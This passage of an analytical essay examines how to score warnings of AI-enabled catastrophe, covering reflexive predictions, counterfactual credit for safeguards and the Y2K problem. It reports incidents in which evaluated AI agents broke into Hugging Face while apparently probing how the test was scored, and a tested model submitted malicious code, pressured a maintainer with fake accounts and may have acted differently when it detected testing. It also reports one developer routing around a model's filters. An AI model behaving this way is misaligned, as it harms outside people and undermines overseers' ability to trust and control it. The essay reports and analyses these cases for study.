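One quiet year roughly halves the odds of a warning of a 50% annual risk, relative to a forecast of almost no risk. The effect on Amodei's testimony depends on which version is scored. A newspaper reader in 2023 might have understood him to be giving a 70% chance of an AI-assisted mass attack within three years. Three quiet years cut the odds of that forecast by more than two-thirds against the 0.3% view. The written testimony gave no probability of an attack, so the same three years are barely evidence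 against it.

Critics who say that the catastrophe never comes are therefore right about some warnings. The absence of harm refutes bold warnings quickly and modest ones hardly at all. If observers would recognize only half of human-caused epidemics as such, the 190 years becomes about 380. If the safeguards in the second scenario are working, the expected risk is 0.4%, and distinguishing that from 0.3% would take about 2,300 years. The absence of harm cannot show whether safeguards are the reason for it.

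If a human-caused epidemic killed 100,000 people next year, it would favor the higher estimate by 5 to 1, because that estimate gave it five times the probability. It would outweigh about 130 quiet years as evidence. Anyone who held the lower estimate could reasonably reply that AI might not have been involved, and investigators would have to trace the epidemic's cause before it counted as realized harm.

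### Can a modest warning be wrong?

A warning that can survive 190 years without the disaster looks suspiciously safe for the person who gives it, because anyone can assign a 1.5% annual risk to almost any disaster and never be embarrassed. Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory, conceded that no observation strictly contradicts a statement of probability. He thought scientists should agree to treat extremely improbable results as refutations, but that is little use here, because the warning gives a year without the disaster a probability of 98.5%.

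Vague dates make warnings even harder to score. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a poll of over a hundred national security specialists that the Institute for Security and Technology released in September 2026. Seventy percent thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. Amodei also said two to three years, in 2023. The experts may well be right, and some of them presumably think the risk has already increased, but the combined figure doesn't separate them from those who expect the increase later. If each survey restarts the two-to-three-year window, there is never a date on which the forecast can be scored.

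The best reply is that people can test the earlier steps toward a catastrophe without waiting for one. Before Active Site's laboratory trial, the median forecaster expected AI to raise novices' success rate from 12% to 27%. Someone who thought AI was no help would presumably have expected it to stay at 12%. Four of the 77 novices with AI succeeded, a result about 33,000 times as likely if the true rate is 12% as if it is 27%. That ratio treats both rates as exact, so anyone less certain of them should change their mind by less. Even so, the eight-week trial gave far stronger evidence for choosing between two views about novices than a century without a catastrophe would give for choosing between two views about epidemics.

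Researchers can also test whether AI models give people access to dangerous information. Bergen cites a July 2026 study by the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism, which asked 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen supplied information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave "real assistance" with making such a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack. If nearly all the models had refused, anyone whose warning depended on easy access would have had to lower their estimate of the risk.

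Attempts are harder to study because few people admit to them. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram and found that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, though not for weapons of mass destruction. This is some evidence that terrorists will use AI when it is useful to them, but it fits equally well with the skeptics' view that they will use it for the bombs and guns they already prefer.

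The trial also showed a limit to this reply to the charge of unfalsifiability. The novices' poor results barely moved the forecasters' estimates of epidemic risk, apparently because the forecasters had never attributed most of that risk to novices. After such a result, a person who warns of AI-assisted epidemics can always say that the real risk comes from graduate students or governments. Sometimes this is true, but critics can only tell whether it is an excuse if the person said beforehand which people and which steps the risk depended on. An estimate of 1.5% with no account of how the harm would come about gives critics almost nothing to test.

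### Early signs in biology

Smaller events of the same kind also provide evidence. If a catastrophe usually follows many failed or minor attempts, those attempts should appear first. Nuclear safety engineers apply this idea by studying minor failures at power plants and estimating how close each one came to damaging the reactor core.

Precursors can settle a disagreement much faster than the catastrophe itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person expects five serious attempts at AI-aided biological attack a year and another expects one. If attempts occur independently, a year with none would have a probability of 0.7% on the first view and 37% on the second, which would favor the second view by about 55 to 1. The calculation only works if outsiders would learn of the attempts.

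The closest thing to such a record is Anthropic's September 2026 account of five cases, uncovered in the previous months, in which researchers used Claude for work that could support a biological weapon. In one, Claude's filters blocked a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The people writing it used a service that hid its users' locations, and its developer later changed the software to send such requests to more permissive models from other companies. In another, a researcher planned experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. The filters limited that person to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that those models had provided mainly clerical help.

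The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* referred to "several potential plots" but also reported that Anthropic could not determine whether the research had a legitimate purpose. Anthropic's own account is milder, describing the people involved as working scientists and not asserting that they meant harm. The company concluded that the cases were evidence of sensitive research linked to states of concern, "not of the imminence" of biological threats that Claude was making worse. A sweep of 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

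These cases show that people with laboratories and training want AI's help with dangerous viruses and will go to some trouble to get it. They do little to support the 2023 warning, which was about people who lacked the skill. They also don't show that amateurs aren't trying, since the company sees only its own customers and chose the five cases because they were notable.

### Two incidents in July 2026

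Cyberattacks are better documented, because small harms are common. In the same report, Anthropic described criminals who broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work, though people still chose the targets. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had found no reported case of an AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish by itself, which it attributed to the systems' unreliability over long sequences of steps.

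Two events in July are relevant to that judgment. During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a real platform where developers share AI models. The evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. In the other event, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's October account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, says that no harm resulted.

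People who warn that AI systems may act dangerously on their own can reasonably call these incidents early evidence. The targets were real organizations and people outside the tests, and OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". On this reading, the incidents did little damage because of the goals the agents happened to have, and agents with the same abilities but more harmful goals might have done much more.

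Skeptics can point out that a cybersecurity evaluation gives agents hacking tasks, so it is not very surprising that some of them hacked. The UK test also ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and the public does not use the model that way. If the models took the tasks for an exercise, their conduct may be a poor guide to their behavior in ordinary work.

The institute's follow-up tests weaken that last argument. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked just as often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. The model may not have believed them. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behavior is hard to interpret.

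The test setting made the attacks more likely than they would be in everyday use, but it doesn't make them harmless. Developers and governments run such tests constantly, and a test with a live internet connection can harm outsiders. The incidents are good evidence that AI systems can attack real targets without anyone intending it, and that the people running the tests had not contained the systems. They are weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, which would have required many more things to go wrong. "Near miss" is probably too strong a term for either incident. They also have no bearing on Amodei's warning about biology, which concerned people misusing AI, not AI acting by itself.

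How much they should change anyone's mind depends on what each side expected. If someone who warned of such attacks had put the chance of one in 2026 at 30%, and a skeptic had put it at 5%, the Hugging Face break-in would favor the warning by 6 to 1. Few people on either side seem to have published a number beforehand, and knowing what happened will influence any number they give now.

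## Warnings that help prevent what they predict

A year without the predicted harm is even harder to interpret if the warning helped prevent that harm. A warning is self-defeating if it would have come true, or been more likely to, had nobody acted on it. Sociologists and philosophers of science developed this idea long before the current warnings about AI, mostly by thinking about banks, crops and elections.

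### Reflexive predictions

The sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a solvent bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumor of insolvency and rush to withdraw their money. In a footnote he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that changes people's behavior so much that "it fails to be borne out". He thought only human affairs worked this way, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

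Philosophers later called both kinds of prediction reflexive. Roger Buck, writing in 1963, used the example of an economist who foresees a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. The growers believe the economist and put their land to other uses, so the glut never comes and the price may even rise. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, reviews the debate and gives Buck's four conditions for a reflexive prediction. In plainer words, they are:

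1. The prediction came out true or false because of how public it was, and with different publicity the result would have been different.
2. The people involved would not have held the beliefs that moved them without that publicity.
3. People believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have if they had heard it.
4. Something about the publicity or its effects was abnormal, or at least surprised the predictor, the person who calls the prediction reflexive, or that person's audience.

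George Romanos proposed a simpler test in 1973. He counted a prediction as reflexive if the way it is worded and spread helps make it true or false. Harel thinks this is too broad. Suppose a scholar predicts how many articles certain journals will publish, and the figure would otherwise be one too high. If he publishes the prediction in one of those journals, he makes it true, although nobody has believed it or reacted to it. Romanos's test does have the advantage, for judging AI warnings, of taking wording and audience into account. The printed and spoken forms of Amodei's 2023 testimony differed in both, so they may have had different effects.

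Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, also loosened the test. He required only that spreading the prediction change the probability of the event, whether or not the event then happens. The words "or been likelier to" in the definition of a self-defeating warning follow Kopec.

### An AI warning under Buck's conditions

Amodei warned in 2023 that AI might soon supply the missing pieces of a biological weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025, and no AI-assisted mass attack has followed.

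This warning could have helped prevent the harm it predicted, because harm depends on whether people can get the model's help and use it, and safeguards can change both. Refusals and filters don't change what the underlying model knows, so the warning could have prevented or delayed the capability's arrival only by leading companies to train weaker models or to train them later.

Buck's first condition is the hardest to establish for a rare disaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's influenza scenario, strong safeguards cut the specialists' estimate of the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. If both figures are right and a warning brought about all the safeguards, the warning would have removed about two-thirds of the risk and would certainly meet Kopec's test. But there would have been a 98.75% chance of no epidemic even without the warning, and the probability that it changed the outcome, as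 Buck requires, would be only about 0.85%. Kopec's version is therefore better for catastrophe warnings, although no one can directly observe a fall in risk from 1.25% to 0.4%.

The second condition is that the publicity was necessary, and the safeguards with the clearest record depended on it least. Anthropic probably didn't need it for its own safeguards, since its staff had learned of the danger from their work with biosecurity experts. OpenAI also had its own tests and framework, so crediting public warnings for its decision would require evidence from inside the company. Legislators are more likely to have learned of the danger from testimony, but in June 2026 Amodei was still asking them to act.

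Buck's third condition is that people believed the prediction and acted on it, and only the second part is easy to establish. Companies published what they did, so they clearly acted. It is less clear that they believed the prediction, since they were guarding against a danger they could not rule out, and a company can also add a filter because it fears lawsuits or bad press. The condition fits a grower who is convinced that a glut is coming better than it fits a company taking a precaution.

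*Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"* (Grünbaum, 1963) praises Buck for seeing that people call a prediction reflexive only relative to some idea of normal conditions. But if companies and governments had adopted every safeguard Amodei asked for, he would hardly have been surprised. Whether his warning met the fourth condition would then depend, oddly, on whether someone else was surprised, such as a newspaper reader who had seen only the unconditional version. That is a good reason to drop the condition for warnings, since people who give them want others to react.

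The forecast in Amodei's written testimony was conditional, so good safeguards would leave it untested, not false. Strictly, a warning can help make itself false only if it is unconditional, as the sentence he spoke aloud was.

### Harel's comparison over time

Harel objects that nobody can verify what would have happened if a prediction had stayed private, so he compares earlier and later predictions from the same theory instead. On his account, a theory is self-defeating if its earlier predictions of some quantity came true, a later prediction of the same quantity was false, and people reacted to the later prediction because they believed it, in a way that was sufficient to make it false. In the wheat case, the economist's theory gets prices right while he tests it privately, then fails after he publishes it and the growers react. If the theory had also been getting prices wrong before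 publication, the growers' reaction would not be a good explanation for its failure.

This also answers Merton's point about the comet. If astronomers predict that an asteroid will hit the Earth and an engineer then invents a way to deflect it, people have defeated a prediction from physics. Harel's real example is the snow leopard, which many scientists expected to die out. Governments and conservation groups responded, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature stopped classifying the species as endangered.

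The asteroid case meets Harel's test easily, because the theory behind it has a long record of correct predictions. The snow leopard case is weaker than he suggests, because he lists no earlier predictions of extinction that came true. The case for a warning of AI-assisted epidemics is weaker still. Until recently no AI system could have given much help, so there are no earlier predictions of such epidemics to check. Amodei's extrapolation from computing power has a fairly good record of predicting what models can do, but Harel requires a record of predicting the same quantity the warning is about, which here is epidemics.

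His test could work for harms that happen often. Suppose a security company predicts the monthly number of break-ins by AI agents to within 5% for two years, then publishes a forecast that the number will double. Its readers patch their systems, and the number stays flat. The company's earlier accuracy is good evidence that the warning prevented the increase, but not proof, because something else may have changed at the same time, such as the police arresting a large criminal group. The test therefore still requires some judgment about what would have happened without the warning.

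### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

A forecaster who knows that people will react could try to build the reaction into her forecast. But people will then react to the adjusted forecast, which seems to require another adjustment, and so on without end. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that a correct public forecast nevertheless exists under fairly general conditions.

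Suppose a disaster has a 20% chance of happening if nobody warns of it, and officials take more precautions when the announced risk is higher. Suppose also that if a forecaster announces a risk of p, the true risk becomes 0.20 − 0.5p.

| Announced risk | True risk once officials react |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 15% | 12.5% |
| 13.3% | 13.3% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 0% | 20% |

The correct forecast is the one that equals the true risk after people react to it. Setting p = 0.20 − 0.5p gives 1.5p = 0.20, so p is 13.3%. Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a correct forecast exists whenever the reaction is bounded and continuous (a tiny change in the announced risk never makes the true risk jump). On a graph of true risk against announced risk, the reaction is then an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right. It must touch the diagonal where the two risks are equal, and every point where it does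 is a correct forecast.

Buck took the proof to mean that a forecaster could keep correcting her figure until it settled. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called this a misunderstanding. Repeated corrections do work in the example, moving the figure from 20% to 10%, 15%, 12.5% and so on toward 13.3%. But if officials react more strongly, so that the true risk is 0.50 − 1.5p and never falls below zero, corrections can fail. The correct announcement is then 20%, but a forecaster who starts at 25% and corrects herself each time will go to 12.5%, then 31%, then 3%, and will end up swinging between 0% and 50%.

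The forecaster could calculate the correct announcement if she knew exactly how people would react. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this includes knowing how far they will believe her. If officials in the first example respond half as strongly, the true risk is 0.20 − 0.25p, and the correct announcement rises to 16%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in well-behaved economies a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

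The proof also fails if the reaction jumps. Suppose that officials do nothing when the announced risk is below 10%, but at 10% or more they take precautions that cut the true risk from 20% to 2%. Then no announcement is correct, because the true risk is 2% after any announcement of 10% or more and 20% after any lower one. AI companies' safety frameworks can create such jumps, since a model that reaches a threshold gets a package of protections and one just short of it may not.

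Harel collects other objections to continuity, some of them less serious. In a town with ten voters, for example, a candidate's share can only be a multiple of 10%, so it cannot vary smoothly. A pollster's forecast could still be close enough for most purposes, but a forecaster facing officials who act when her forecast reaches 10% will always be off by at least eight percentage points. She can avoid the problem by announcing two conditional forecasts, 20% if officials do nothing and 2% if they act, which are both correct whatever the officials decide.

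A forecast that changes the risk also undermines the Brier score's incentive to be honest. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, a mathematical post about AI systems that make forecasts, calls a forecast a "fixed point" if it matches the forecaster's belief once she has announced it. In the first example, the fixed point is 13.3%, and announcing it gives an expected score of about 0.116. Announcing 22.5% gives a better score, about 0.099, even though the true risk would then be under 9%. Exaggerating improves the score because it makes the disaster less likely, and a rarer event is easier to predict. In the example where officials act at 10%, the forecaster gets the best score by announcing exactly 10%, five times the resulting risk.

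### Weak, strong and vicious reactions

Harel calls a reaction weak if the forecaster could predict it and the people reacting are not trying to prove her wrong. The wheat growers who only wanted a better price are an example. Adding refusals to a chatbot after a warning about misuse is another, since Amodei named such measures in advance. In these cases a correct forecast may or may not exist, depending on whether a small change in the forecast can cause a sudden jump in the reaction.

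A strong reaction is one that nobody could have predicted, usually because somebody invented something, as the asteroid engineer did. Harel concludes that a correct public forecast is impossible in such cases. This conclusion is too strong for forecasts that give probabilities, because a forecaster can put a 30% chance on a useful invention without knowing what it will be. Harel also concedes that inventions upset forecasts that nobody has reacted to, and argues only that an alarming prediction makes an invention more likely.

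In a vicious reaction, people set out to falsify the prediction. Harel imagines wheat growers who think a government economist has set the price too low, and who grow less than he predicted to discredit him. They can do this because the forecaster commits first, and anyone who controls the result can then choose a different one. This could happen to capability forecasts, because an AI company that wanted to embarrass a critic could delay a model or a test result past the critic's date. Vicious reactions are mostly irrelevant to forecasts of harm. People who prevent an epidemic make the forecast false, but they would have acted the same way if they had learned of the danger from someone else.

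People can also react to a forecast in opposite ways. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Suppose a forecaster announces that most AI companies will skip costly safeguards. Hermits would respond by adding safeguards, which would make the forecast wrong. Trackers would skip them too, so a pessimistic warning can help to bring about the carelessness it describes.

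### Dupuy's prophet of doom

A warning can help prevent a disaster only if people react to it. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy starts from the problem that people can know a disaster is coming and still not believe it. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy retells Günther Anders's parable about Noah, who is tired of announcing a flood that nobody takes seriously. Noah puts on mourning clothes and tells a crowd that they are the dead he is mourning. When they ask when the catastrophe happened, he answers "Tomorrow." That evening a carpenter comes to help him build an ark so that the prediction "may become false".

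Dupuy thinks that a warning of something that might happen leaves its listeners free to hope that it won't. To move them, the prophet must present the disaster as part of a fixed future. But if they believe him and prevent it, the future was not fixed and he was wrong. *Diabolical Diagramming* (Shores, 2022) describes Dupuy's reading of the biblical Jonah, who ran away from his mission because he foresaw that the people of Nineveh would repent, that God would spare them, and that Jonah would look like a false prophet.

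Dupuy admits that there is no paradox on the ordinary view of time. A preventive warning is not strictly a prediction, since it describes only what would have happened without precautions. He thinks this view is why warnings fail to frighten anyone, and he proposes another, "projected time", in which the future is fixed and the past and the future determine each other. The prophet must then look for a future that will still come about after people have heard about it, which is a more metaphysical version of the fixed point in the wheat and risk examples. The catastrophe cannot be the fixed point, because a deterrent that worked perfectly would be, in Dupuy's word, "self-obliterating". His answer is that people's efforts will prevent the catastrophe "barring an accident", which must have some small probability because otherwise nothing in the future would be left to frighten them.

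Dupuy's solution runs into difficulty with the officials who act at 10%. After they act, a 2% risk remains, which corresponds to Dupuy's accident. If the forecaster announces 2%, the officials relax and the risk returns to 20%. Dupuy's solution works only if people take a small chance of something terrible as seriously as a certainty. But if they do, the prophet could just announce the small chance, without assuming a fixed future. Dupuy would reply that the accident is already part of the future, not one possibility among several, but it is hard to see why that should change what an official does.

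Other objections are more practical. Dupuy recognizes that people who think a disaster is certain may give up. His remedy is for them to focus on a moment after the disaster rather than on the disaster itself, which is a lot to ask of the public. Shores adds that the plan requires everyone to coordinate around the same feared future, although some people profit from the present course. Benoît Pelopidas worries that without a political program people will do nothing and hope for luck. *Vivre avec l'incertitude* (Dupuy and Grinbaum, 2005) comes closest to offering such a program. It proposes that institutions keep reassessing their choices with the judgment of later generations in mind.

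Anthropic and OpenAI added protections in 2025 without anyone persuading them that disaster was certain, which is some evidence against Dupuy's account of what moves people to act. A defender of Dupuy could say that filters are cheap, and that the companies have been much slower to accept anything that would hold back development. That is a fair reply, but a prophet who presents an unlikely disaster as certain gets a Brier score of 1 if it doesn't come, and has less credibility the next time.

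### No disaster, for different reasons

Suppose someone announces a 20% risk of disaster and no disaster occurs. At least four different histories are consistent with this, and the table gives invented figures for each.

| History | Risk if nobody had given the warning | Risk after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defeating warning | 20% | 2% |
| False warning | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Harm prevented for other reasons | 2% | 2% |
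| Lucky escape | 20% | 20% |

A warning is false, in this sense, if it badly overstated the danger. If others were already taking precautions, the speaker may have been right about the danger but made no difference. A speaker can also exaggerate and still do some good, as when the real risk was 5% and the warning cut it to 2%.

The outcome is the same in every row, so only evidence about the danger and the precautions can distinguish them. Active Site's trial provides a little of that evidence. Its novices mostly failed even with the safety filters off, so the filters on public models in the summer of 2025 probably prevented few attacks by complete beginners. A warning of imminent attacks by beginners at that time would have been closer to false than to self-defeating. The trial does not establish whether the same is true of people with laboratory training or of the stronger models of 2026.

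The preparedness paradox is a mistake people make after a precaution succeeds. Because little harm occurred, they conclude that the danger was small and the precaution unnecessary, as many did after the Year 2000 computer problem. One reason, according to Dupuy, is that a prevented disaster never becomes real to people, so the effort to prevent it looks useless in retrospect. The mistake can also increase later risk. When levees keep a plain dry for decades, people come to believe that it doesn't flood, and they build houses there.

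People make a similar mistake when luck rather than preparation saved them. Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) includes an abstract by Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time and take more risks. Those who see it as a disaster that almost happened are less prone to this. People could see the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face either way.

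The paradox is also convenient for anyone whose warning was false, because harm is absent after both a successful warning and a false alarm. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought it unjust to mock alarmists whose disaster never came, and Dupuy (2020), in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, notes that the French "collapsologists", who predict the breakdown of industrial society, accept his view. Anyone who appeals to the paradox therefore has to show, with evidence other than the absence of harm, that the danger was real and that the precaution reduced it.

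## Credit for a harm that did not happen

When people say that a warning worked, they usually point to a precaution that someone took and to a harm that never came. To connect the two, they need three premises:

1. Without the precaution, the harm would have come, or would have been much more likely.
2. The precaution stopped it, and not something else.
3. The warning brought about the precaution.

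Suppose an AI company adds a filter to its model after a public warning about biological weapons, and no attack follows. The warning may still have prevented nothing. Perhaps nobody who asked the model for help could have done the laboratory work. Perhaps a would-be attacker easily got around the filter but gave up because no supplier would sell him DNA. Or perhaps the filter did stop an attacker, but the company would have added it anyway on its lawyers' advice.

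The conclusion can be unlikely even when every premise is plausible. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the danger was real, a 70% chance that the filter worked if the danger was real, and a 70% chance that the warning prompted the filter if both are true. The chance that the warning worked is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%.

Each premise involves a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if one thing had been absent. Counterfactual credit is the share of an avoided harm that this comparison assigns to a warning or safeguard. Judging whether the filter worked means imagining the same world without it, while judging whether the warning worked means imagining a world without the warning, which might still have the filter.

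### The catch and the wall

Asking what would have happened without the filter can give a misleading answer if something else would have prevented the harm. Philosophers have studied this problem mostly with examples about murder and broken glass. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, describes an assassin who poisons a victim's coffee. If he hadn't, a second poisoner would have. The victim would have died either way, but people still judge that the assassin killed him.

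The philosopher John Collins explains in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption* how David Lewis dealt with such cases in 1973. Suppose Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw another. Lewis looked for a chain of events in which each depends on the one before. The successive positions of Suzy's rock between her hand and the bottle form such a chain, but no such chain connects Billy's standing by to the broken glass. This answer fails if Billy also throws and his rock arrives a moment too late. Lewis eventually abandoned the theory in that form.

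Safeguards are harder still, because the chain has to end in something that did not happen. Collins took up this problem in an earlier article, *Preemptive Prevention* (2000). A ball is flying toward a window and a fielder catches it. A second fielder just behind her would have caught it if she had missed. Most people would say that the first fielder saved the window. In a variant that goes back to the philosopher Michael McDermott, a brick wall stands in place of the second fielder, and people are much more reluctant to say that the catch saved anything. The window would have survived without the catch in both versions, so whether it would otherwise have broken cannot explain the difference. Collins argued that people consider how far-fetched it would be for the backup to fail, and a fielder dropping a ball is much less far-fetched than a ball going through a brick wall.

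Most of the novices in Active Site's trial failed even with the safety filters off, so a filter that refused to help a novice make a biological weapon in 2025 deserves little credit, because that person would probably have failed anyway. A trained virologist who lacked only a little specialized knowledge may have faced no other obstacle, and the same filter would deserve much more credit for refusing to help them.

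The question of what prevented the harm may have no single correct answer. *Of Humean Bondage* (Hitchcock, 2003) argues that philosophers should stop looking for *the* causal relation and describe the many ways events can be connected. Someone judging a warning or choosing a safeguard can more usefully ask how much the risk would change if one factor were absent.

### Two safeguards and a warning

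Take an invented example with two safeguards, such as refusals by AI models and the screening of DNA orders.

| Safeguards in place | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Refusals only | 1% |
| Screening only | 1% |
| Both | 0.1% |

Together the safeguards cut the risk by 9.9 percentage points. Removing either one raises the risk only from 0.1% to 1%, so each seems to deserve credit for 0.9 points, which leaves 8.1 points uncredited. If each instead gets credit for the 9 points it would have cut alone, the credits add up to 18 points, more than the 10% risk without any safeguards.

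In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of sharing a joint gain among the people who produced it. His method averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have arrived. Refusals add 9 points if they come first and 0.9 if they come second, for an average of 4.95. Screening adds the same amounts, so the two shares total 9.9 points.

All of these figures are correct, but they suit different decisions. A company thinking of dropping its refusals should look at the 0.9 points. Those points may still be worth a lot of money, because losing them makes disaster ten times as likely. A government deciding whether to have any safeguards should look at the 9.9 points. The 4.95 points are a fair way to divide credit, but neither decision would change the risk by that amount.

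The warning can be included as a third contributor. Suppose neither safeguard would exist without it. The warning then adds nothing if it is counted first, 9 points if it is counted second and 9.9 if it is counted last, for an average of 6.3. The average would be much lower if the companies would have added refusals anyway.

| | Warning | Refusals | Screening | Rise in risk had nobody given the warning |
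|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both safeguards depended on the warning | 6.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 9.9 |
| Only screening depended on the warning | 1.8 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The last column is the better measure of whether a warning worked, because it shows what would have happened without the warning. The warning mattered eleven times as much in the first case as in the second, although the danger and the safeguards were identical. Crediting a warning therefore requires knowing why the precautions were taken, which is often harder to find out than whether they worked.

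Even that measure gives odd results when several people give the same warning. If five experts each say enough to persuade a government, removing any one of them changes nothing, so none of them gets credit. Many people besides Amodei warned about AI and biology in 2023, so his testimony may have made little difference by itself even if the warnings together made a large one. It makes more sense to estimate the effect of the whole group and judge each speaker on whether they described the danger accurately.

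### The Year 2000 problem

In the 1960s and 1970s, programmers saved scarce storage by recording years as two digits, which meant that many of their programs would read 2000 as 1900. During the 1990s, people feared that power, water, banking and air traffic control might fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Martyn Thomas's *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) gives an estimate of $300 billion to $500 billion for worldwide spending on the problem, but describes the figure as "not well evidenced". The date passed with few serious failures. Some people have since cited the episode as evidence that preparation works, and others as evidence that experts exaggerate.

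In *Y2K*, the Australian economist John Quiggin says that much of the effort was a mistake, a view he held before the event. He belonged to a small group of skeptics known as Pollyannas, who accepted that some critical systems needed correcting in advance but argued that most organizations should "fix on failure", dealing with faults as they appeared. The research firm Gartner had suggested that about 30% of failures would happen before 2000, so when 1999 brought no serious incidents, the Pollyannas correctly predicted a non-event even for the schools, businesses and countries that had done little or nothing. Most other people expected those places to suffer badly, and official advisories told travelers to avoid countries such as Italy and Russia.

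Places that did little about the millennium bug resemble the patients in a medical trial who don't get the drug. If they fared as well as places that prepared, the preparation probably had little effect. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, noticed the contrast before 2000 in *The Millennium Bug* (1999). British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending nine-figure sums, while their counterparts in South Korea and the Czech Republic, with similar equipment, were doing nothing. He concluded that "they could not both be right".

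Thomas replies, in effect, that countries that did little still benefited from repairs made for others. Suppliers corrected their software and equipment because their most worried customers insisted, and the corrected versions were then available to everyone else. The work also became cheaper. In 1996 repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code, but automated tools eventually cut that to a few cents, so late starters could catch up. An article in The Conversation makes the same argument about South Korea and Russia. Italy had also done some work of its own. According to an estimate Thomas quotes, Italians spent $2.5 billion on the problem in 1999, or $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States and $38 in Venezuela.

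This reply is sound but incomplete, because suppliers could only correct what they had supplied. Programs that organizations had written for themselves would still have had their faults. If such programs had been as dangerous as people feared, some of the organizations that did nothing should have suffered badly. Most of the failures Thomas lists from around the world are mild. Courthouse computers in Italy, for example, got prisoners' dates wrong by a century. This favors Quiggin, though Thomas also argues that computer systems turned out to be less dependent on one another than people had feared.

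### Faults found and harm prevented

Thomas also lists faults that engineers found in time. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile would have failed to fire. When a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, the reactor shut down. Chrysler ran the same test at a car plant in 1997, and the security system would not let anyone in or out.

These tests are excellent evidence that the faults were real, but weaker evidence of how much harm they would have done. Thomas himself says that 15 nuclear reactors in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States shut down after the date change, and he reports no disaster as a result. Chrysler would presumably have forced a few doors and lost some production. Faults were also rare in some places. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that only 83 used dates, and only about three of those had a problem.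 Kraft still regarded every controller as critical, because it had to stop a production line if it could not be sure that the food was cooked properly.

The worst case was at nine British hospitals, where software miscalculated pregnant women's dates of birth from January 2000. More than 150 women got wrong test results, and some at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome were told they needed no further testing. Nobody found the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusually high number of babies with the condition. Waiting to fix software until it fails works if the failure is obvious and reversible, and this one was neither. This is the best evidence in Thomas's lecture that searching for faults in advance was worthwhile, at least in medicine.

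Anderson came closest to measuring the harm directly. Cambridge University has more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, which treat patients, run particle accelerators and house students. In 1999 the university collected their lists of faulty equipment, and he considered what would have happened if each fault had gone unnoticed until January 2000. None would have done serious damage. If an electronic door system failed, for instance, someone could fit a metal lock in half an hour. He concluded that if the university had done nothing it "would not have been much worse off".

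However, Anderson was imagining a world in which Cambridge did nothing while its suppliers did their usual work. Manufacturers had already provided patches for all the major equipment affected, such as magnetic resonance scanners. His survey therefore measures something like the 0.9 points in the invented example, while Thomas is concerned with something like the 9.9. Both men could be right, because Cambridge's own effort may have been mostly wasted even if the world's effort was not. Anderson also recognized that a university was a poor guide to banks, and he still thought that a large company might collapse.

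The survey is valuable partly because he wrote it up three weeks before the date, when the outcome could not influence anyone. In July 1998 he had estimated a 5% chance of serious national disruption, 15% of lesser disruption, 60% of disruption through business failures overseas, and 20% of no measurable damage to the economy. If there was no measurable damage, his 20% estimate gets a poor Brier score of 0.64. By December 1999 he was much less worried because he had examined the systems.

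### Who deserves credit for the repairs

Many organizations needed the warnings about the year 2000 problem. In a 1995 survey of 535 British organizations, 70% of computing managers were fully aware of the problem but only 15% of senior managers were, and 8% of organizations had done a full audit. By 1997 auditors were telling clients that they could not approve the accounts without proof that critical systems would work, and boards paid attention.

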